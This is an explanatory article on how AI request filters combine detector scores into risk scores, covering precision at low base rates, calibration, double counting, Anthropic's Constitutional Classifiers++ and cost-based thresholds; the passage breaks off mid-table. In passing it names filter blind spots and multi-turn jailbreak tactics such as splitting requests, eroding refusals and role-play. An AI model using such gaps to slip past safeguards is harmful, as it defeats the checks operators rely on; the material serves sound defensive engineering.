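# Risk scoring in AI request filters and the retuning of weights from reviewed errors

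## How a request filter scores requests and how it errs

A request filter, or guardrail, is software that checks the requests people send to an AI model, and often the model's replies, and decides whether to allow them. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around that training. A filter is separate from the model, so it gives the operator a second check without changing the model.

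Many filters take several measurements of each request and combine them into one number, the risk score. Each measurement has a weight that sets how much it counts, and the operator's first guess at these weights will be partly wrong. Operators adjust the weights after reviewing the filter's past decisions for mistakes. How well this works depends on which mistakes they can find, which depends heavily on how rare violations are.

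### The path of one request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get into a home router after losing the password. Before the request reaches the model, the filter passes it to a set of detectors, each a rule or a model that measures one thing. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that IBM built from three kinds of detector. Classifiers label a passage with a category such as violence or self-harm. Extractors pull out strings such as names or phone numbers. Comparison detectors search for matches with stored reference text, for instance to catch a leak of proprietary material. All the detectors run at the same time, so detection takes only as long as the slowest one.

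Detectors differ in how much they report. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company's free moderation model returns one overall flag, a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, and a score for each category. The scores are more useful to a filter because, unlike the flags, they distinguish a borderline case from a blatant one.

Each measured quantity that enters the risk score is a factor. For the router question, the factors might be 0.6 for hacking, 0.1 for a jailbreak attempt and 0 for personal data. The filter gives each factor its own weight, combines them into a risk score of, say, 0.55, and compares the score with one or more thresholds. Suppose the operator has chosen to warn the user at 0.5, reroute the request to a weaker model at 0.7 and block it at 0.9. The filter then warns the user and lets the router question through.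 Rerouting is a compromise, because a weaker model can probably still help someone locked out of their own router but is less useful to an attacker. In OneShield, a component called the policy manager receives the detectors' combined findings and can take other actions, such as masking personal data and letting the rest of the text pass.

Finally, the filter records the factors, the score, the weights used and the decision in its audit log. It records the weights because they change over time. If someone later judges that the router question deserved no warning, the entry shows whether the hacking detector's output was wrong or was reasonable but weighted too heavily.

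Real products often repeat the sequence at several points. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes three such checkpoints for an image generator. Classifiers read the request before generation starts, a second model checks every text and image that goes into the generator, and the same model checks the finished picture before the user sees it. A violation at any checkpoint is enough to stop the request.

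### Counting the errors

A false positive is an acceptable request that the filter blocks or reroutes. A false negative is a violating request that it allows. (A request that gets a warning and then an answer counts as allowed.)

Both terms depend on someone being able to say which requests violate the policy, and that can be harder than it sounds. In *TWGuard*, a study of a filter for Taiwanese users, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) point out that a prompt about same-sex marriage may call for different labels in Taiwan and Singapore, though both are Mandarin-speaking. At least two annotators labelled each of their prompts and discussed any disagreements, and the team left out prompts whose labels remained uncertain. A live filter has to act on every request, including the uncertain ones. The figures that follow assume that the labels are right.

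A hypothetical filter receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 violate policy. It blocks 3,000 requests and reroutes none, which keeps the counting simple.

| | Violates policy | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 800 | 2,200 | 3,000 |
| Allowed | 200 | 996,800 | 997,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate, the share of all requests that violate policy, is 0.1% here. Recall, the share of violating requests that the filter blocks, is 80% (800 of 1,000). The false positive rate, the share of acceptable requests that it blocks, is 0.22% (2,200 of 999,000). Precision, the share of blocked requests that violate policy, is 27% (800 of 3,000). Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 99.76%, but it is nearly worthless for this purpose because a filter that blocked nothing would reach 99.9%.

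These measures differ mainly in what they divide by, which can change how good a filter looks. OpenAI tested its image filter with prompts that its staff had designed to produce violating pictures. In the standard mode, an automated grader judged that 685 of the 3,112 resulting images violated policy. The filter missed 27 of these, a recall of 96.1%. OpenAI also reports the result as 99.1% "safe output", which counts the same 27 misses against all 3,112 images. In the generator's "thinking" mode, which reasons and uses tools before it draws, recall was lower, at 87.5%, but safe output was slightly higher, at 99.2%, because the model had produced far fewer violating images for the filter to catch.

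The same test gives some idea of what a second check adds. In the standard mode, the image check alone caught 87.3% of the violating images and the prompt check alone caught 77.2%. If their misses were independent, about 2.9% of violating images would have got past both. The actual figure was 3.9%, so the two checks miss the same images more often than chance would predict. A second check also gives every acceptable request another chance of being wrongly blocked. OpenAI published no false positive rate for this test, so it is unknown how often the checks blocked acceptable requests while achieving this high recall.

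### Why most blocks can be wrong

A false positive rate of 0.22% looks negligible, and still 73% of the blocks in the running example are mistakes. The two rates apply to groups of very different size. The filter catches 80% of a group of 1,000, and wrongly stops 0.22% of a group of 999,000, and the second product is the larger. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

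Before the filter runs, the odds that a given request violates policy are 1 to 999. A block multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false positive rate, here about 363. A block is therefore strong evidence by most standards, but it raises the odds to only 363 to 999, or about 4 to 11. For half of the blocks to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.08%. For nine in ten to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only about one acceptable request in 11,000.

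Precision therefore depends on both the filter and its traffic. The dataset of Chu and colleagues has a base rate of 7.18%. At that base rate, the filter in the running example would have a precision of 97% if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same.

Chu and colleagues, citing an earlier dataset, describe 7.18% as the natural rate of unsafe conversations between people and AI systems. Their own data suggest a much lower rate. Nearly half of their unsafe prompts came from a language model that they had instructed to write unsafe variants of safe ones, and most of the others were posts from a bulletin board. Among 21,012 distinct prompts that people had actually sent to a Taiwanese chatbot, the annotators confirmed 48 as unsafe, or 0.23%. The true rate may be higher, since they read only the 930 prompts that automated scoring had picked out. Still, 0.23% is much closer to the 0.1%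 of the running example than to 7%, and at that rate the filter's precision would be about 45%.

TWGuard's results also help put the example's false positive rate in context. Its rate was 3.7 percentage points, or 94.9%, lower than that of the strongest competing filter, which implies rates of about 0.2% for TWGuard and 3.9% for the competitor. On a million requests a day at the example's base rate, TWGuard would wrongly block about 2,000 requests and the competitor about 39,000.

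### Precision in live use

OpenAI (2026) released a classifier for child sexual abuse images on 16 November 2026, with a model card, a document on how a model works, how well it performs and where it falls short. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an announcement from the maker of a free review tool that works with the classifier, reports that OpenAI explains in the card why precision on a held-out evaluation set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. A held-out set consists of labelled examples that developers keep out of training. Such sets usually contain a far larger share of violations than ordinary uploads do, which raises precision, as the formula above shows.

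OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images and find roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A flag from the new classifier would therefore be about 1.9 times as likely to be correct (1 ÷ 0.52). The same improvement in the running example would leave 1,560 blocks a day, 800 of them correct, and raise precision from 27% to 51%.

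A doubling does not show how high precision is, and early results from outside companies vary. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers only flags above a high threshold, where precision should be higher, and a company may choose not to ban a user even when a flag is correct. An operator who wants to know a detector's precision on its own traffic will have to measure it there.

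A single recall figure can also mislead when recall differs widely between groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged "Black", against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. They credit OpenAI for making the gap visible and note that other developers publish no such cards, so nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better.

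### How far filters differ

Few studies compare commercial request filters side by side. An older one, Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, reports tests completed before 10 March 2025, and the platforms have had well over a year and a half to change since then. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor that sells products for protecting AI systems and so has some interest in finding the built-in filters inadequate. The study is still useful for the size of the differences it found.

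The researchers tested the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms, which they did not name. They kept the underlying language model the same and set every filter to its strictest level. They sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks. The harmless prompts were mostly general questions, mathematics problems, image descriptions and requests to review code, with some that used words like "kill" innocently. The jailbreaks came from a public benchmark, and each had already worked against at least one model. The last column below applies each filter's measured rates to the running example's base rate of 0.1%.

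| | Harmless prompts blocked at input | Jailbreaks blocked at input | Precision in the test | Precision at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 65 (53%) | 98% | 35% |
| Platform 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 112 (91%) | 95% | 13% |
| Platform 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 114 (92%) | 47% | 0.7% |

Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but produced 125 more false positives. Of its 131 wrong blocks, 95 were mathematics questions and 25 were code reviews. On the other two platforms, every request the input filters wrongly blocked was a code review. Errors this concentrated suggest a particular cause that an operator could find and fix. The filters on the models' replies added almost nothing, catching two jailbreaks on one platform, one on another and none on the third. Unit 42 attributes this largely to the model's own refusals, which often left the output filter nothing to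 block.

The last column is a rough projection, because real users do not send mathematics, code and known jailbreaks in the proportions of the test, and one false positive in 1,000 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about half a percent. But the drop from the fourth column to the fifth does not depend on these details. Violations made up 11% of the test prompts, and a filter that looks nearly flawless at that rate can be wrong in most of its blocks when they make up 0.1%.

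### From errors to adjustments

An operator who wants to improve on such numbers works in a loop. The filter scores each request, decides how to handle it and logs the decision. Reviewers then read a selection of the log and mark the errors. The operator adjusts the weights, and someone tests the new ones before they go live. Much of this needs tools beyond the detectors. ROOST's list of what an organisation needs around a detector includes review queues, records of each decision and a channel for appeals.

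Reviewers find false positives much more easily than false negatives. In the running example, a reviewer who opens 100 blocked requests will find about 73 false positives, but would have to open about 5,000 allowed requests at random to expect even one false negative. Appeals widen the gap, because people complain about wrong blocks but hardly anyone reports that a filter let their violation through. Unless the operator deliberately searches for false negatives, nearly all the evidence will support loosening the filter.

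## Combining several factors into one risk score

The effect of a weight depends on the rule that combines the factors. Suppose four detectors score a request 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. Two common rules are averaging the scores, which gives a risk score of 0.275 if the weights are equal, and taking the highest score, which gives 0.95. Small changes to the weights will not close that gap.

### Four rules and what they assume

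The table below applies four rules to this request. It writes p₁ to pₙ for the factors and w₁ to wₙ for their weights. The last rule uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a request violates policy divided by the probability that it does not:

L = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, while 0.95 has 2.94 and 0.05 has −2.94.

| Rule | Formula | Score for 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
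|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, with weights that add up to 1 | 0.275 |
| Maximum | the largest of p₁ to pₙ | 0.95 |
| Noisy-OR | 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ) | 0.957 |
| Weighted sum of log-odds | b + w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ, converted back to a probability | 0.003 |

Each weight in the average is 0.25. Each weight in the log-odds sum is 1, and the constant b is 0.

In a weighted average, three low scores pull down one high score. A filter that blocked at 0.275 would catch this request, but it would also block a request that scored only 0.275 on all four detectors. Raising the first detector's weight helps only with the kind of violation that detector looks for. Because the weights add up to 1, at least one of the four must be 0.25 or less, and a detector with that weight cannot raise the combined score above 0.25 by itself.

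Noisy-OR uses every factor, while the maximum uses only the highest. If each factor p is the probability of a different kind of violation, and the kinds occur independently, then 1 − p is the probability that a given kind is absent. The product of these terms is the probability that all kinds are absent, and subtracting it from 1 gives the probability of at least one violation.

The log-odds sum gives the lowest score, because three readings of −2.94 outweigh one of +2.94. This is reasonable if all four detectors measure the same thing, since three confident low readings are good reason to doubt one high reading. But it is a mistake if the first detector measures hacking and the others measure self-harm, violence and personal data, because a request can be about hacking without involving any of those.

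### Where averaging hides harm and where it helps

*SRD-GUARD*, a request filter designed by Wang, Wan and Wang (2026), uses both an average and a maximum. It rewrites each request in five more direct versions and has four language models rate the original and every version from 0 to 10. It then averages the four ratings of each text and blocks the request if any average reaches 6. Averaging makes sense across the raters because they all judge the same words and differ partly by error. The filter in effect takes the maximum across the texts, since one plain rewording is enough to expose a harmful aim. However, a text that one model considers as dangerous as possible may not trigger a block, because ratings of 10, 4, 4 and 4 average 5.5.

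Averaging over time can hide harm completely. In *G-CARB*, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) tested gates meant to stop an AI agent before it takes a harmful action. One gate kept the rate of harmful steps within a set limit, where the rate counts a run's harm once and divides by the number of actions in the run. Yet in three of the four settings that the team highlights, harm occurred in the same share of runs as with no gate (13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5%). Many harmless steps had made one leak or improper payment look negligible. The gate also had access only to the current action, which made harm harder to prevent, but dividing by the number of actions is enough to cause the dilution.

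Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of acceptable requests, and their errors are independent, a filter that blocks any flagged request will wrongly block nearly 1% of acceptable requests. In the running example, that is almost 10,000 requests a day.

*ReAP* (2026), a study of robots, measured this trade-off with two alarms, one that detects a failure under way and one that predicts a failure from the robot's next actions. With one robot-control model, 75 of 150 runs failed. Acting when either alarm went off caught 62 of the failures and wrongly interrupted 21 successful runs, while requiring both caught 41 and interrupted 6. The predictor alone would have caught 58 and interrupted 13, so adding the other alarm caught four more failures and interrupted eight more successful runs. At those rates, adding it in the running example would catch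 53 more violations each day and block about 107,000 more acceptable requests. With a different control model, however, adding the same alarm caught nine more failures and interrupted one more successful run. An extra detector's value depends on what it catches that the others miss, which an operator can learn only by measuring it.

Noisy-OR is vulnerable to an accumulation of weak signals. Twenty factors of 0.05 give 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of security alerts, uses a running version of the rule with safeguards against this. Each new signal updates the risk of the user or device concerned:

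new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − w)

Here w is the signal's own score divided by 1 + log(1 + f), where f is how many times a day the rule behind it fires. With natural logarithms, a signal of 0.9 from a rule that fires 100 times a day has a w of only 0.16, and it would take seven of them in quick succession to reach the alert level of 0.7. The system also requires either two distinct signals or a single one with a w of at least 0.5. The risk halves every six hours.

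In *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification*, Ismail, Ibrahim and Mahmoud (2026) describe a phishing filter that combines scores for an email's links, header and text. On 10,677 emails, noisy-OR beat the simpler rules they tried, but this result is preliminary because they used stand-ins for the link and header scores. They also calibrated the scores before combining them, a step that every rule mixing several factors depends on.

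### A common scale and calibration

Adding factors makes sense only if a given number means roughly the same thing from every detector. If one detector scores from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1, the first will outweigh the second. *STARS* (2026), a study of AI agents that call on add-on skills, rescales each of its two risk scores before averaging them. It takes a low and a high reference point from past scores, subtracts the low point from the raw score, divides by the distance between the two points, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. If the reference points were 20 and 80, a raw score of 50 would become 0.5.

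Even when detectors score on the same range, the same score can correspond to different probabilities of a violation. Perhaps 2% of the requests that one detector scores 0.6 violate policy, while for another detector the figure may be 40%. A detector is calibrated when its scores, read as probabilities, match the observed frequency of violations, so that 60% of the requests it scores 0.6 are violations. Calibration is a separate goal from ranking requests correctly. In *STARS*, weights that favoured the score for the specific request over the score for the skill often brought more high-risk cases to the top of the list, but could also worsen calibration.

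The usual tool for calibration is logistic regression, which finds the constants a and c that best fit a set of labelled examples:

log-odds = a + c × score

Forensic scientists use it to turn a raw similarity score into a measure of how strongly the evidence supports one hypothesis over another. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) uses it to assess whether two texts have the same author. To combine several systems, the study extends the formula to several scores, each with its own weight, so the same calculation that calibrates one score can also combine and calibrate several.

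The forensic version assumes even odds before the evidence, so its result expresses only the strength of the evidence. A filter can do the same and then add the base rate through the constant b. This correction can be large. Ismail and colleagues trained their link detector on a collection in which 54.8% of links were phishing, but they put the share in real incoming mail at roughly 1%. If the detector's probabilities were right for the training data, a link it rated 95% likely to be phishing would have about a 14% chance of being phishing in real mail.

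The base rate also changes how to read the four factors at the start. On traffic where 0.1% of requests violate policy, a well-calibrated score of 0.05 is fifty times the base rate and a clear warning sign. In the table's log-odds sum, that score lowered the total, which is correct only for detectors calibrated on an even mix of violating and acceptable requests.

### Double counting

Adding log-odds is the right way to combine independent evidence, because each finding multiplies the odds by some number, and multiplying numbers is equivalent to adding their logarithms. In the running example, the odds start at 1 to 999. If two independent detectors fire and each multiplies the odds by 20, the odds become 400 to 999, a probability of about 29%.

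If the second detector only repeats the first, perhaps because both react to the same word, its alarm adds no information. The odds stay at 20 to 999, a probability of 2%. A filter that still multiplied the odds by 20 twice, and blocked at 25%, would block such requests and be wrong about 50 times out of 51.

If these were the filter's only two detectors, the damage would be limited, because requests would still rank in the same order and the operator could raise the threshold. The problem is harder to fix when a filter counts one kind of evidence many times and another kind once. This happens in the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), a free collection of rules for website firewalls. Its documentation, *Anomaly Scoring*, explains that each matching rule adds points according to its severity: 5 for critical, 4 for error, 3 for warning and 2 for notice. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, an attack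 that hides database commands in user input, so a real attempt can easily score 15 or 20. An attack that only one rule covers scores at most 5, so a threshold of 10 would always let it through. The total therefore depends partly on how many rules people have written for each attack.

The statistical remedy is to give overlapping factors smaller weights. *LogCDM* (2026), a study of anomalies in computer logs, gives the formula for the best weights when the factors follow bell curves with the same spread and the same correlations among violating and acceptable requests:

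w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ lists the average value of each factor among violating requests, and μ₀ lists the averages among acceptable ones. The matrix Σ records how much each factor varies and how closely the factors vary together. If two detectors each have a standard deviation of 1, separate the two groups by the same distance d, and have a correlation of r, the formula gives each a weight of d ÷ (1 + r). This weight is d when the detectors are uncorrelated and falls toward d ÷ 2 as the correlation approaches 1. Halving the weights is just enough to bring the 29% above back down to 2%.

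Logistic regression finds suitable weights from labelled examples, so operators need not work out the correlations themselves. It assumes that the log-odds change linearly with each factor, but it does not require the factors to follow bell curves. It can, however, produce weights that look wrong. Suppose one detector separates the groups by 2 and a weaker one by 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are then about 3.3 and −1.7. Subtracting the weaker detector's score makes the total more accurate because that score mostly repeats the stronger detector's noise, but it also makes a request look safer as its score on the weaker detector rises.

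*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) describes a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The system uses logistic regression to combine three factors: sequence similarity to known toxins, ratings by a panel of five language models, and closeness in meaning to descriptions of known toxins. If any weight comes out negative, the procedure drops the factor with the most negative weight and fits the rest again, so that a rise in any factor cannot lower the score. Hasan also tested whether all three factors were needed. The panel ratings and the description factor were enough together. Adding sequence similarity caught no more toxins and raised the average false positive rate by half a percentage point. That rise amounts to a single harmless protein in ten small tests, so it is weak evidence that sequence similarity does harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

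### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes in detail a filter that combines two detectors by their log-odds to stop Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first detector is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that the guarded model computes internally as it writes. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The second detector is a separate classifier, trained from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, that reads the reply together with the request.

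The filter works in two stages. The probe scores every exchange, and if its score passes a threshold, the filter sends the exchange to the classifier. It then computes a final score from the two detectors' logits, another name for log-odds:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Because these weights add up to 1, the rule is a weighted average of log-odds, which gives a very confident detector more influence than an average of probabilities would. If the probe gives 0.999 and the classifier gives 0.3, the formula yields a probability of 0.97, while averaging the probabilities with the same weights would yield 0.68.

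The team studied the weights in an earlier experiment, using about 7,000 exchanges from people it had asked to try to break the filter. It first set every detector and combination to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations, so that none could look better just by being stricter. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and equal weights were close to the best. The researchers chose the best weights on the same data they used for the comparison, which makes the result look a little better than it is, though the effect is smaller than usual if equal weights do almost as well.

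The choice of partner mattered more than the exact weights. Pairing the Haiku-based classifier with a second, smaller classifier brought only a modest gain, although that pair costs more to run. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did, so the probe was more likely to catch what the Haiku-based classifier missed. The formula from *LogCDM* helps explain both findings. Two equally good detectors should get equal weights whatever their correlation, and together they separate the groups by d × √(2 ÷ (1 + r)). The second detector improves the separation by only 3% at a correlation of 0.9, but by 41% at zero. The probe alone was almost as good as the Haiku-based classifier, so the formula would predict near-equal weights.

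Anthropic tested the finished filter in a shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow run, a filter processes live traffic and records its decisions without enforcing them. The first-stage probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the filter flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. The probe can make frequent mistakes because each one uses some computation but does not cause a refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filter's total extra computation was roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

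The 0.05% flag rate is lower than the first published version's 0.38%, but an earlier two-stage design without the probe refused even less, 0.036%. The main gain over that design was an eightfold reduction in compute. Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Neither gives the share of those refusals that were correct, so precision is unknown, and the figure shows only that there were at most 500 false positives per million queries, against 2,200 in the running example. The policy is also much narrower than a general filter's, which makes a low rate easier to reach.

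The final formula does not show that the classifier can correct the probe only when the probe's score is too high. Exchanges that the probe scores too low never reach the classifier, so the weight of 0.45 has no effect on them. Only a lower escalation threshold or a better probe would help in those cases.

### When fixed weights fail

Near-equal weights worked for Anthropic because the two detectors measured the same thing about equally well. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses fixed weights for three very different factors. Its filter scores whole conversations to catch harm that builds up over several individually acceptable messages. The factors are how far the conversation has drifted from its opening topic, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed, and whether the model's refusals are becoming rarer. The filter rescales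 each factor to run from 0 to 1 and applies default weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20.

They tested the score on generated conversations of eight user messages each, half of them harmful and half harmless counterparts on similar topics. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The default weights reached 0.523. They then searched for better weights on separate validation data and found 0, 0.05 and 0.95, with the 0.95 on the decline in refusals. These weights reached 0.784 on the test data.

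That factor was itself doubtful. The authors measured refusals with a list of keywords, which agreed with a trained safety classifier's labels on only 11.5% of 200 messages, no better than chance after correcting for expected agreement. The weights found by the search may therefore depend on a habit of wording in the generated conversations, and a search on the same kind of data cannot reveal that.

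Results for each kind of harm show why the default weights did so badly overall. The right-hand column gives results for a small neural network that the authors trained to combine the same three factors with a few others and track them from message to message.

| How the harm builds up | AUROC, default weights | AUROC, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a harmful request into innocent parts | 0.941 | 0.905 |
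| Wearing down the model's refusals | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Piecing together facts about a person | 0.417 | 0.971 |
| Drawing the model into a role | 0.268 | 0.864 |
| Burying a harmful request among long harmless ones | 0.255 | 0.974 |

The default weights worked very well for two kinds of harm, but for the other three they tended to score harmless conversations above harmful ones. For facts about a person, this was an accident of the data. The harmless conversations discussed famous people such as Marie Curie and contained more names and places than the harmful ones about invented people, which raised their disclosure factor. A single set of non-negative weights cannot correct a factor that rises with risk for one kind of harm and falls with it for another. Separate weights for each type of risk can help, as can a model that accounts for interactions between factors. However, when the network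 was trained on four kinds of harm and tested on the fifth, its average AUROC was only 0.628.

### Rules that weights cannot override

Operators want some violations to block a request regardless of any reassuring factors. A hard block therefore acts on one factor alone. The Core Rule Set achieves this by setting its default threshold for incoming requests at 5, the score of one critical rule. Other rules can only add to the total, so any critical match blocks the request, while less severe matches block it only if their scores add up to at least 5.

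This works only while the threshold stays low. Cloudflare, which offers the OWASP rules in its own firewall, uses thresholds of 25, 40 or 60, with 40 as the default. A critical match adds 5 points, so a request needs eight of them to reach 40. CRS's documentation criticizes Cloudflare by name and warns that high thresholds let attacks through. Cloudflare, in turn, warns that even a threshold of 25 may block ordinary file uploads. Both concerns are legitimate, but under a high threshold, a rule that was meant to block a request by itself can do so only when several others also match. An operator troubled by false positives could instead correct the rules that cause them and leave the others able to block a request on their own.

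Operators can also choose a different rule for each group of factors. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes a system that does this to score AI agents, rather than single requests, from 0 to 100. The system uses the maximum score for the sensitivity of the data an agent handles, because an agent with access to health records is high-risk whether or not it also reads internal memos. It adds up the scores for technical powers, because an agent that can run code and control the operating system is more dangerous than one that can do only one of these. Each group can contribute at most 60 points, so a long list of minor items cannot fill the scale.

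*KYA* then multiplies the total when certain factors occur together. For example, it multiplies the total by 1.5 if an agent both runs code and accepts input from outside users. Each multiplier must be at least 1, their product cannot exceed 2, and the final score cannot exceed 100. In a test on six sample agents, the multipliers moved two into a higher risk category, one of them from 63 points to 94. The 100-point limit also discards information, since two agents with 86 and 100 points before multiplication both ended at 100. Customers may make the default weights stricter but not looser. Quadri based these defaults on published guidance, internal tests and expert judgement, and leaves calibration against real outcomes to future work.

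One formula can compromise between the maximum and the sum. Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, describe how the security company CrowdStrike detects abuse of its own products. Experts sort warning signs into four levels of severity. The highest level present supplies most of the score, lower levels add a little, good signs lower it, and the filter cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Each additional sign at the same level adds less than the one before. The formula for this is 1 − e^(−αt), where t is the number of signs and α sets how fast the effect levels off. If α is 1, one sign produces 63% of the level's full effect, two produce 86% and three 95%. This limits double counting without the need to measure correlations.

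In five months on live data, 23 of the 173 alerts that investigators reviewed from CrowdStrike's new system were correct (13.3%), compared with 71 of 1,925 from its older rules (3.7%). The new system also included an anomaly detector and tuned weights, so the formula accounts for at most part of the improvement.

A rule can also override the weights in the other direction. The phishing filter of Ismail and colleagues treats any link to one of 10,000 popular domains as legitimate and skips all further checks of that link. The filter can therefore weight the remaining links aggressively without blocking well-known sites, but a phishing page hosted on one of those domains would pass the link check.

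Rules that end the checks early also leave gaps in the audit log. CRS can optionally block a request as soon as its headers reach the threshold, which saves inspecting the body. According to its documentation, this can hide other problems. When an operator corrects a false positive in the header rules, the same request goes on to the body rules, where it may trigger false positives that nobody had seen before.

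## Choosing weights and thresholds for each type of risk

A factor's weight should reflect how strongly it indicates a violation, and the threshold should reflect how bad each kind of error would be. An operator who is especially worried about weapons should therefore adjust the threshold rather than double the weapons detector's weight. Doubling the weight doesn't make the detector more accurate. In a sum of log-odds, it also makes a low weapons reading count twice as strongly as evidence of safety, which makes the filter less cautious about those requests.

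### The cost rule

Suppose a request violates policy with probability p. Wrongly blocking an acceptable request costs C_FP, wrongly allowing a violating one costs C_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it is a mistake only if the request is acceptable. Allowing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Blocking is therefore cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

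block when p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a wrong block are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived a more general version that includes the costs and benefits of correct decisions. In one of the paper's examples, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. If it approves a payment, it loses the full amount when the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% when it is honest. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2%, so the same evidence of fraud could justify refusing the larger payment but not the smaller one. The same reasoning supports using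 different thresholds for different types of risk in a request filter.

The harm done by a miss is the harm that blocking the request would have prevented. If the user could find the answer with a search engine, blocking prevents little harm, however alarming the topic. Wrong blocks can annoy users, and Chu and colleagues report that false positives also raised maintenance costs when they ran their filter in the field.

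Few operators can measure the harm of either error, but they only need the ratio between the two. They can estimate it by asking how many wrong blocks they would accept to catch one more violation. At the rates measured with the first control model, the second robot alarm in *ReAP* would add about 2,000 wrong blocks to the running example for each extra violation caught (107,000 ÷ 53). It is worth adding only if a miss is at least 2,000 times as harmful as a wrong block.

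If a filter has no detectors, a high ratio can justify blocking all traffic even when violations are rare. At a ratio of 1,000, the threshold is about the same as the running example's base rate. Blocking all traffic would then produce a loss of 999,000 units a day, slightly less than the 1,000,000 from allowing all of it. A filter with detectors should allow only requests that look safer than average.

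Some common methods imply a ratio that nobody has chosen. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of formal guarantees for filters, selects its "optimal" thresholds with the Youden index, which amounts to maximising recall minus the false positive rate. The index gives one percentage point of recall the same value as one percentage point of false positives. In the running example, those points represent 10 violations and 9,990 acceptable requests, so the index would treat a miss as 999 times as bad as a wrong block. The usual default threshold of 50% treats the two as equally bad. The machine-learning library scikit-learn uses that default, though its *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that it is most likely not optimal.

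The cost rule also requires p to be a real probability, which a weighted average of detector scores usually is not. Elkan discusses a simple type of classifier that usually ranks examples correctly but tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He suggests finding by experiment the score that corresponds to the desired probability. An operator who wants a 2% threshold would look in labelled data for the score at which about 2% of requests are violations. Elkan also recommends estimating probabilities first and applying costs afterwards, rather than building costs into the training data by changing the mix of examples. The operator can then change a threshold without refitting any weights.

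### One request, two profiles

A weight profile is the set of weights used for one type of risk. Suppose someone pastes a neighbour's name, address and phone number into a chatbot and asks how to get into the neighbour's router. A filter might score the request as follows:

| Factor | Value | Weight for privacy | Weight for dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
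| Manipulation attempt | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Personal data | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Risk score | | 0.72 | 0.62 |

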